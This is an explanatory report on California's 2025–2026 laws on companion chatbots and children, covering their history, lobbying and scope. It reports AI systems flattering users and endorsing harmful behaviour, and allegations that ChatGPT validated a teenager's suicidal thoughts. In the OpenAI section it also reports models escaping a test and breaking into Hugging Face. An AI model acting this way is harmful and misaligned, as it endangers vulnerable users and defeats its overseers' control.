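# California's 2026 Chatbot Disclosure and Child Protection Laws

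## What are companion chatbots, and what has California enacted?

A companion chatbot is an AI program that talks with its user like a friend, partner or confidant and continues the relationship across conversations. California has two main statutes on these programs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. (SB stands for Senate Bill and AB for Assembly Bill, after the chamber where a bill started.) SB 243 places duties on operators, the people and companies that make companion chatbots available to users in California. Among other things, operators must keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Newsom signed the second statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's rules for children, meaning anyone under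 18, with a much longer set, most of which take effect on 1 July 2027.

### Companions and assistants

Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples of companion chatbots. Their users choose or invent a character, give it a name and a temperament, and talk to it, often for months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *SB 300* (2026) that millions of people use such chatbots as friends, mentors and romantic partners.

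Companion chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how these models are trained in *SB 1119* (2026). Developers give a neural network unfinished text and have it predict the next fragment. When the prediction is wrong, the training process adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, repeating this until the output reads like human writing. To make a companion from such a model, an operator typically gives it a description of the character and some record of what the user said in earlier conversations. The model then continues the conversation in character. Very little of this is specific to companionship, and the same model can write as a reference librarian or a girlfriend.

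General-purpose assistants run on the same kind of model. The best known is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. People use it to draft letters, write code and do homework, and OpenAI does not sell it mainly as a friend. But users can ask it to act as a friend, or just confide in it. General-purpose assistants can now also draw on past conversations.

Training also pushes assistants towards behaving like companions. After the first round of training, developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This leads to sycophancy, a bias towards telling users that they are right. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited work by Stanford computer scientists who compared AI answers with answers from ordinary people. The AI answers endorsed a user's deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average. After a single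 sycophantic exchange, participants were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted the sycophantic system more and wanted to use it again, which gives the maker of any chatbot, whether or not it is sold as a companion, a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

Companion chatbots can be defined by how they are marketed or by what they can do. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, in *SB 1119* (2026), described them as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance, which excludes ChatGPT. The statutory definition depends on a system's capabilities, including whether it can meet a user's social needs, so a general-purpose assistant may well qualify. Some early readers assumed that such assistants do. Rumage (2025), in *California Is Cracking Down on ‘Companion Chatbots’ With This New Law*, presented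 SB 243 as a law about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT".

### How many teenagers use them

The choice between those two tests matters because teenagers mostly use general-purpose chatbots rather than dedicated companion apps. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025). It found that 64% used AI chatbots, and roughly three in ten did so every day. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 59% of teenagers. Character.AI, the only companion service on Pew's list, was used by 9%.

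In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information and 54% had used them for help with schoolwork. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, but 12% of American teenagers is still a couple of million people.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that has campaigned for chatbot legislation in California, reported much higher numbers in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), based on a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

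More teenagers reported using companions in Common Sense Media's survey than reported using any chatbot in Pew's. This is partly because Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever tried a companion, and probably also because of how it worded the question. It asked about digital friends or characters that one can talk to at any time, and a teenager who chats with ChatGPT in the evenings could reasonably answer yes. Pew's figures are the better guide to which products teenagers use. Between an eighth and a third of teenagers rely on a chatbot for company, depending on how the question is worded.

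### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths did much to bring the laws about, and they fall on either side of the line between companions and assistants.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the service, and against its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had built a chatbot that presented itself as a real person and a lover, that her son had come to depend on it, and that the service had no adequate response when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go forward. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had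 agreed to settle. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established whether the allegations were true.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, which a news report carried by ArcaMax called a "general purpose chatbot". His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint in November 2025. It argued that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, that he had been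 at risk before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. At the end of 2025 the case was still open, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

Press accounts sometimes state part of the family's case as fact. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that Raine died "after receiving tips from ChatGPT". Xinhua was more careful, writing in *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) that he died after interacting with ChatGPT.

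The order of events connects SB 243 to Setzer's death and Adam's Law to Raine's. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, about ten weeks before Raine died. Of the two deaths, only Setzer's had occurred by then, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. The legislature passed it on 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines filed their suit. Adam's Law, named after Raine, came a year later. A law limited to products sold as companions would have covered the service Setzer used but not the one Raine used.

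### The statutes and their dates

A California statute ordinarily takes effect, meaning it becomes part of the law, on 1 January after the governor signs it. Some or all of its duties often don't apply until a later date, called the operative date, which is set in the statute's text. The 2027 dates under "Takes effect" below are based on the 1 January rule.

| Law | Subject | Signed | Takes effect | Duties operative |
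|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) | Age signals from operating systems and app stores | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, as first enacted |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Children's use of companion chatbots | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
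| Chatbot toy moratorium (probably the second law amending SB 243) | Toys with built-in chatbots | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027, for four years |
| AB 1609 | Customer service chatbots | Between 10 and 30 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not before 1 January 2027 |

*Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists both SB 243 and the Digital Age Assurance Act. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems and app stores to tell an app the user's age bracket. It is not a chatbot law, but the table includes it because a chatbot's operator can learn from that signal that a user is a child. Its 2027 date comes from the 2025 text. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, reported that one of the bills Newsom signed with Adam's Law "expands and revises age-checking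 requirements".

Adam's Law deletes the SB 243 duties that applied when an operator knew that a user was a minor, according to the official digest in CalMatters' bill record. SB 243's general duties, such as the suicide protocol, still apply to users of every age. For children, the new law adds risk assessments, parental controls, default time limits and outside audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no other US law that requires either the risk assessment or the audit from companion chatbot operators.

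AB 1609 covers customer service chatbots, which the definition of a companion chatbot excludes. It would apply to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. They would have to disclose that the customer is dealing with a chatbot and offer a way to reach a human agent, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). Newsom had not yet acted on the bill when he signed Adam's Law, and had until 30 September to do so.

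The fourth row needs explanation. Tobey and colleagues counted two laws signed on 10 September as amendments to SB 243. One is Adam's Law, but the other appears to be neither AB 1988 nor SB 300. AB 1988 would have made a chatbot suspend its replies after repeated signs of a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Its author had the final hearing in a Senate committee cancelled on 26 June, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *AB 1988* (2026). SB 300, a direct amendment to SB 243 by the same Senator Padilla, got further but went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

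That leaves the toy law as the most likely answer. CalMatters listed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16 among the bills signed that day. An early draft by Padilla, the California Senate's *Toys* (2025), used SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and its section numbers came just after SB 243's. The draft ban covered toys for children aged 12 and under and was to lapse on 1 January 2031, four years after laws signed in 2026 ordinarily take effect. The match is good, but it rests on a draft and a one-line news summary, so the identification is only probable.

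Newsom signed 13 bills on 10 September. They included social media laws such as AB 1709, which is separate from the chatbot statutes and bars platforms from offering addictive feeds and autoplay to users under 16.

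## Why did California pass a second law within a year?

Two chatbot bills reached Governor Newsom in the autumn of 2025. He signed the milder one, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064, but promised to work on a replacement. That promise led to Adam's Law. The debate over all three bills was about which users the rules should protect and how much of a chatbot's behaviour its operator should be responsible for.

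### What SB 243 lost before passage

SB 243 covered much more in the summer of 2025 than it did when it passed. Bennett (2025) described the 3 July text for the Assembly in *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*. That version required operators to remind every user, adult or child, that the chatbot was artificial, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Operators also had to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging heavier use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Outside auditors would check compliance regularly, and operators would publish a summary. Each year, operators would also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide.

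The enacted law requires no audits and has no rule on rewards or engagement. It keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. Everyone else gets a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The annual report remains but covers less. Operators must give the number of crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, but they don't have to count the times a chatbot raised suicide unprompted.

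TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, had led the opposition. Bennett quotes its complaint that the definition of a companion chatbot included general-purpose models, which it thought were much less likely to deceive anyone. TechNet asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a user's "social needs". It also argued that audits and reports would cost the makers of such models a lot and do little to protect users. The industry got a shorter list of duties but not the definition it wanted. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), TechNet was still complaining in a letter a year later that SB 243's definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". TechNet wrote in the same letter that legislators had dropped the audits after the industry explained the burden and the risk to confidential information.

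The legislature removed the audits within about two weeks of the final vote. Bennett's analysis still treats them as part of the bill, and it was written no earlier than 26 August, because it cites a newspaper article of that date about Adam Raine's death.

Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reported that some child safety groups thought SB 243 was weaker than AB 1064. They objected mainly to the word "knows". SB 243's protections for minors applied only when an operator had actual knowledge of a user's age, and a company that never asks can truthfully say it doesn't know. The groups also expected disputes over when a reasonable person would be misled. But Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, which offers a mental health chatbot but is not one of the large AI companies, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance".

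### AB 1064 and the veto

As introduced, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring and some facial recognition. It would also have made developers classify their systems by the harm they could do to children, and get a parent's written consent before training a model on a child's personal information. Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill considerably before it reached the governor. The final version barred operators from offering a child any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of listed behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

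Newsom vetoed it the same week he signed SB 243. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that the bill could unintentionally produce "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He said he would work with legislators on a bill for the following year that built on SB 243.

Read literally, AB 1064 could have banned children from nearly every chatbot that met its definition, possibly including ChatGPT. A language model that helps with homework is also capable of writing almost anything else, and no training method yet guarantees that it won't. Operators can make harmful replies rare, but they can hardly call them unforeseeable when examples have already appeared in lawsuits. Bauer-Kahan disagreed, telling Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. A court might have supported her view by reading "foreseeably capable" to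 mean a realistic likelihood, but operators would have had to decide whether to admit children without knowing how a court would rule.

Character.AI provides some evidence of how operators respond to that sort of risk. Facing several lawsuits, it announced in late October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, though no statute required this. The simplest way for a service in that position to comply with AB 1064 would have been to do the same. Supporters of the bill might well have considered that a success, at least for products sold as companions.

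Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on lobbying by technology companies. It wanted a stronger bill to pass quickly in 2026.

### The ballot measure

Californians can also pass statutes themselves, by voting on an initiative. After the veto, Common Sense Media prepared an initiative on AI and children, and OpenAI prepared a competing one. On 9 January 2026 they announced that they would merge the two initiatives, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said the country had never had a stronger measure on young people's safety with AI.

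The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required AI companies to give parents tools to monitor and limit a child's use, and to make it possible to notify parents when a child expressed an intent to self-harm. Companies would also have had to publish their child safety policies and submit to independent audits, with the reports going to the state. The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements and imposed penalties. By backing the act, OpenAI supported outside audits four months after the industry had got them removed from SB 243.

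Child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations objected to the measure and to how it came about. Their open letter of 18 March was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Process matters more than usual with an initiative because, under the state constitution, the legislature can't amend a statute that voters have passed unless the voters approve the change or the measure itself allows it, so a loophole can last a long time. Children Now, an advocacy group, thought this measure had "numerous loopholes", gave only partial protection and would be hard to enforce.

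Business groups disliked the idea too. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless it was amended, still praised it for keeping the subject in the legislature, "where it belongs". So the bill's supporters and opponents agreed that legislators should write the rules. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold.

Much of the initiative's content survived in the bills that followed, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as building on its framework. The initiative had provisions on age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. OpenAI had therefore helped draft the starting point for Adam's Law before the legislature took it up.

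### Two bills become one

Senator Padilla carried the new proposal in the Senate as SB 1119. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. In April, SB 1119 cleared two Senate committees by 7 to 0 and 13 to 0, and AB 2023 cleared its first Assembly committee by 13 to 2, according to *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Wicks' office. Maria Raine testified in favour. The full Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 to 0 in May, and it became the vehicle for the law.

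Few legislators opposed the bill, so the dispute was over its wording. By July the opponents included the Chamber's coalition, TechNet and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups. Other groups wanted the bill to do more. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support it only if it included provisions from a New York bill that drew on AB 1064. The teachers' union CFT wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with children.

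Lawmakers rewrote the bill twice in August, changing it in different directions. According to CalMatters' record of the drafts, the 17 August version was in several ways the toughest. It gave operators a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" to a minor of a covered harm, the bill's term for four kinds of injury to a child. It required operators to keep every child's conversations for as long as the chatbot was in use plus ten years. If an operator had reason to know that a child had died or seriously self-harmed, it had 12 hours to review the conversations, tell a parent where possible, and report to local authorities and the Attorney General.

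The version of 28 August, the last before the vote, removed the general duty, which was probably the biggest change of the summer. An operator that builds the listed safeguards has a defence, but under a general duty families could still have sued over whether the product was too dangerous. The same draft limited the record-keeping duty to conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, with records kept for at least three years, and dropped the 12-hour deadline. It also named the statute Adam's Law.

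A smaller edit shows how the law deals with Newsom's objection to AB 1064. The June version required operators to implement "measures that prevent" a chatbot from producing listed kinds of harmful reply. This became reasonable measures "that prevent" them on 17 August, and reasonable measures "to prevent" them on 28 August. The first wording could make an operator liable whenever a harmful reply got through. The last requires only a reasonable effort, which a company can make while still admitting children.

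The table compares the 25 June text with the enacted text. The last column is based on the positions that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded for its 1 July hearing. A request may match a later change without having caused it.

| Subject | Text of 25 June | Enacted text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the Attorney General adopted rules | Every two years, the first generally by 1 January 2029; operators with under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 | Oakland Privacy proposed a two-year cycle; the Chamber's coalition, TechNet and the American Innovators Network objected to the burden |
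| Punitive damages | Open to both prosecutors and families | Gone from both lists of remedies | The Chamber's coalition called the liability rules too punitive |
| Notice to parents with a linked account | Within 12 hours, on a substantial risk of any covered harm | "As soon as practicable", on a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; the operator may offer a direct link to a crisis line instead | Unclear |
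| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise, simulated romance, claims of a special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance | The Chamber's coalition wanted specific conduct named; CFT, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted simulated intimacy banned |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot | The Chamber's coalition and the American Innovators Network |
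| Push notifications to children | Off by default overnight and in school hours | Off by default at all times | Unclear; TechNet had opposed fixed hours |
| Suits by families | For actual harm from any violation | For actual harm from breaking the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or harmful replies | TechNet opposed a second private right to sue |
| SB 243's rules for known minors | Stayed in force alongside the new ones | Deleted | TechNet wanted the overlap removed |

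Most of these changes favoured operators, but the one on flattery gave both sides some of what they wanted. The June text defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences mainly to keep the user engaged, and "excessively" by the effect on the user's autonomy. The Chamber's coalition called this subjective. An amendment on 17 August replaced the term with a list of particular behaviours, several of them close to what the child safety groups had been asking for. This gave operators more definite wording but also more behaviours to prevent. An amendment on 28 August removed one item from the list, a ban on chatbots "expressing an emotional attachment to the child".

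On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39 to 0. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, gives both counts and traces the provisions on harmful replies to AB 1064. Much of that vetoed bill's list of harms therefore became law, attached to a duty that operators can meet without excluding children.

Padilla's SB 300, which dealt with sexual content, went to the inactive file at an Assembly member's request the day before those votes. SB 243 requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against a chatbot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 300 would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit material of any kind, including text, for known minors. It was most likely shelved because it had become redundant, not for lack of votes, since it had cleared its last committee 13 to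 0 on 13 August. SB 300 amended the passage of SB 243 that Adam's Law deletes, and Adam's Law has its own rules on obscene and sexual abuse material.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI had spent 2025 arguing against state AI laws. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, endorsed the goal of a single national approach while some Republicans in Congress were proposing a moratorium on state regulation. That August, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by following federal or international ones. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws.

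In 2026 OpenAI worked on the text of SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, a vice president for global policy, dealt directly with the bill's three authors. A source told Forlini there were "moments of intense negotiation" but couldn't disclose which points caused them. OpenAI said its role was to educate legislators about how current models work. It argued that chatbots differ from social media because they have no endless scroll and because, according to its data, most teenagers use them for specific projects. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Forlini reports that Anthropic, which doesn't admit users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the law, and the enacted text does exempt adult-only services from most duties.

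Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in the week before the vote. The final amendments came at the end of that week, on 28 August, three days before either chamber voted on them. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), has the same date and says the company "strongly supports" the bill. OpenAI must have known the final wording almost as soon as it existed, and had very probably agreed to it. That doesn't establish that OpenAI asked for the general duty or the punitive damages to be removed, because the trade associations had attacked the liability rules for months and four other large companies were in the talks.

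OpenAI's support for this law fits a wider plan. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that, with Congress deadlocked, Lehane has lobbied state by state for rules that could add up to a national policy, which he calls "reverse federalism". The company endorsed an Illinois approach that includes mandatory outside audits. In August 2026 it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law for the most advanced AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and made the request after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

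People who have followed the company interpret the change differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 1119 and wanted it stronger, told Politico that the Illinois endorsement was a pleasant surprise. Wicks said of Adam's Law that its authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards" through months of negotiation. O'Leary wrote that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety". The organisations behind the March letter had already accused OpenAI of writing its own rules. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) on the SB 53 request took a middle position, allowing that preventing harm may be part of what OpenAI wants.

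The drafts contain some evidence for each side. OpenAI had already announced linked parent accounts, alerts for acute distress and a parental switch for memory in September 2025, after the Raines sued, so a law requiring similar features costs it less than it costs a competitor that has none. It also endorsed only the version of the bill without a general duty of care or punitive damages. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would have had little reason to back a text that exempts most of them from audits until 2032. And while OpenAI was the defendant in the Raines' case, it accepted a right for families to sue, which TechNet was still fighting in July.

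## Which chatbots and companies do the laws cover?

SB 243, Adam's Law and the toy law that Newsom signed alongside it use the same definition of a companion chatbot, in section 22601 of California's Business and Professions Code. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not the purpose it is sold for, and very probably includes ChatGPT. Most of Adam's Law applies to fewer companies than the definition covers, because a service that keeps children out has only two duties under that law.

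### The definition

Under SB 243, as reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a companion chatbot must have "a natural language interface", so people can type or talk to it in ordinary language. It must also give "adaptive, human-like responses", which rules out phone menus and probably older bots that pick from a fixed list of replies. Anything built on a large language model meets both conditions, whether it is a virtual girlfriend or a tool for searching case law.

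The hardest condition to apply is the next one, that the system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". SB 243 doesn't define social needs, but in ordinary English they would include friendship, affection and having someone to confide in. The chatbot only has to be capable of meeting these needs, so it doesn't matter whether its maker intended this or how many people use it that way. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims told clients that purpose is not the deciding factor for a chatbot outside the exclusions, and that more chatbots will probably qualify as the technology improves. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) likewise concluded that the definition probably covers some general-purpose assistants.

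The last condition, which concerns relationships, is loosely worded. A chatbot meets social needs "including by" having human-like features and being able "to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A chatbot that keeps no memory of past conversations is outside the law if these features are requirements, but it may be covered if they are examples, which is what "including" usually introduces in a statute. Lawyers' summaries differ. Eichen and Leong treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary, while Bass, Berry & Sims joins the two features with "or". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York's companion chatbot law refers to retaining a user's history and starting conversations unprompted. California's law mentions neither, which makes it slightly broader.

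Adam's Law gives courts a reason not to read the condition too strictly. It requires operators to turn off persistent conversational memory (a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones) by default for children. If a chatbot without memory no longer counted as a companion chatbot, an operator could escape all the other rules by obeying that one. A court could avoid this result by treating the relationship as an example rather than a requirement, or by holding that a chatbot is still "able" to sustain one if a parent can turn its memory back on.

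### The exclusions

Section 22601 excludes three kinds of bot from all three laws. Adam's Law also excludes two kinds of provider, but only from its own rules.

| Exclusion | Conditions | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Business bots | People use the bot "only" for customer service, technical assistance, internal research, a business's operations, or "productivity and analysis related to source information" | All three laws |
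| Video game characters | The bot is a feature of a game and its replies stay within the game. It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on anything else unrelated to the game | All three laws |
| Voice devices | A stand-alone consumer device works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant. It neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces output "likely to elicit emotional responses" | All three laws |
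| Colleges | A postsecondary institution offers the chatbot exclusively for use in educational settings | Adam's Law |
| Workplaces | An entity offers the chatbot exclusively to employees, contractors or other personnel, for use at work | Adam's Law |

General-purpose assistants don't qualify for the first exclusion because of the word "only." People use ChatGPT for productivity and analysis, but also for many other things.

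The exclusion for voice devices covers only speakers that can't sustain a relationship, such as simple ones that play music and set timers, and these are probably outside the definition already. A newer speaker that runs a language model and remembers its owner's conversations would probably not qualify. A voice assistant on a phone doesn't qualify because it isn't a stand-alone speaker.

The college exclusion covers the institution but doesn't mention its supplier, so a company that licenses a chatbot to a university may still be an operator. The workplace exclusion is wider. The June version covered an employer and its employees, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted version covers any "entity" and adds contractors and other personnel. Neither exclusion affects SB 243, so a college whose chatbot meets the definition must still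 have a suicide protocol.

### Operators and the adult-only tier

Under both laws, a company is an operator if it makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, wherever the company is based and whoever built the chatbot. Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a business can therefore become an operator by deploying another company's chatbot, and advises such businesses to require compliance in their contracts with suppliers.

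Adam's Law then divides operators by whether they admit children. Those that do must follow the whole law, including the safeguards, parental controls and risk assessments. An operator that identifies and excludes children only has to establish its users' ages and, from 1 July 2027, publish a high-level description of how it does so. Public prosecutors can sue over either duty. Families can't sue over them under Adam's Law, because their right to sue covers only certain safeguards for children whom an operator admits.

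Forlini reports that Anthropic, whose assistant, Claude, doesn't admit children, negotiated an exemption, but the exemption is only partial. If Claude is a companion chatbot, Anthropic still has both duties of the adult-only tier, and a minimum age in its terms of service won't be enough, because the tier depends on actually determining users' ages. Adult-only services also have SB 243's general duties, including the suicide protocol, the annual report and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

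Companion services can use the same tier. Character.AI will have only two duties under Adam's Law if it enforces its ban on children in the way the law requires. ChatGPT admits teenagers, so it will have all of the law's duties.

The wording of the tiers leaves some gaps. An operator may give all its users the protections for children instead of establishing their ages. But most of the statute applies only to an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined". Read literally, the statute would require an operator that never determines anyone's age to provide the safeguards, but not to carry out the risk assessment or the audits. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and a court could reasonably reject that reading, but the text supports it.

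The text also doesn't specify what happens when a child gets past an adult-only service's age check. A service that checks properly but makes a mistake presumably still counts as excluding children, but its claim to the lighter tier is much weaker if it learns that a user is 14 and does nothing.

### Six products

A romance app is the easiest case because it meets every part of the definition and no exclusion applies. In practice it will also have to be adult-only. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest" in a child, so a romance app that admitted children would have to turn off its main feature for them.

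ChatGPT meets the definition on any ordinary reading, though neither statute names it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2026 that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". Many of these systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has advertised that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". However, courts don't have to follow a committee's analysis, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee described companion chatbots as products marketed for companionship.

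The legislature's later actions are better evidence. It adopted the same definition for Adam's Law after the privacy committee published this reading and TechNet's complaint about it. On the same day, it passed the toy law, which amends section 22601. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the amendment adds a definition of "toy" but does not change the definition of a companion chatbot. OpenAI also worked on the text of Adam's Law for months, which suggests it expected the law to apply to ChatGPT.

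Whether the laws cover an AI tutor for schools depends on whether it can meet social needs. A tutor that will only discuss algebra may not be capable of that, but one that remembers a pupil, encourages her and will talk about her bad day probably is. The exclusion for educational institutions covers only colleges, and its inclusion suggests legislators thought some educational chatbots would meet the definition. A school district that gives the tutor to its pupils may be an operator, like the company that made it, because both make it available. The Los Angeles Unified School District nevertheless supported Adam's Law.

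All three laws exclude a bank's help bot if customers use it only for customer service. The case is harder if the bot is built on a general language model and will also discuss a customer's divorce. Because the exclusion depends on how people use the bot, a few customers who talk to it about personal matters could in theory make the bank lose the exclusion. Even then, the laws would apply only if the bot met the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum was unsure whether repeated customer service conversations could count as a "sustained" relationship. A bank can remove most of the doubt by making the bot refuse to discuss other subjects.

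The video game exclusion covers a character only if it "cannot" discuss the listed subjects or hold a conversation unrelated to the game. A written instruction to stay in character therefore isn't enough if players can get the character to ignore it. Read strictly, the exclusion would cover few characters that run on a language model, because no one can yet guarantee what such a model will never write. A court might accept a character that goes off topic only after determined effort by the player, but the text doesn't include that exception. The law also defines a video game as one played on an "electronic amusement device", a phrase that fits arcade machines and consoles better than phones.

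The sixth product is a chatbot that a small developer builds on another company's model. If the chatbot meets the definition, the developer is an operator because it makes the chatbot available to users. The developer's size affects only when audits begin. The developer also chooses its own tier, so it can't rely on the model company's ban on children if it admits them to its own app.

It is less clear whether the model company is also an operator. The developer is the more natural operator of the finished product because it supplies the character, the interface and usually the memory, while the model company sells access to a model. But neither statute rules out two companies making the same chatbot available, and a family's lawyers would have good reason to sue the larger company as well.

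### Should the test be purpose?

TechNet objects to the definition and in effect asks for a purpose test, which would limit the laws to products designed or sold for companionship. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that any rules must also suit "general productivity assistants accessed by a 17-year-old for school work". Pew's surveys support TechNet's account of how teenagers mostly use chatbots. Under Adam's Law, the default limit of two hours a day applies equally to schoolwork and companionship.

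Supporters of the broad definition answer that children become attached to general assistants too. The committee wrote that the design of these systems has "led to intense social and romantic relationships". It also listed eight cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence by a teenager or young adult, six involving ChatGPT and two involving Character.AI. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT has far more users than Character.AI, many of the claims are unproven, and some cases involve help with planning an attack rather than attachment. In the Finnish case, for example, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to help draft a manifesto before stabbing three girls.

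Adam Raine's case is more directly relevant, because a purpose test would have excluded the product he confided in. Such a test would also be easy to evade, since a company could sell the same girlfriend chatbot as a "personal assistant". State enforcers haven't limited their attention to chatbots sold as companions either. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a joint letter about harmful chatbot behaviour to makers of companions such as Replika and Nomi, and to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

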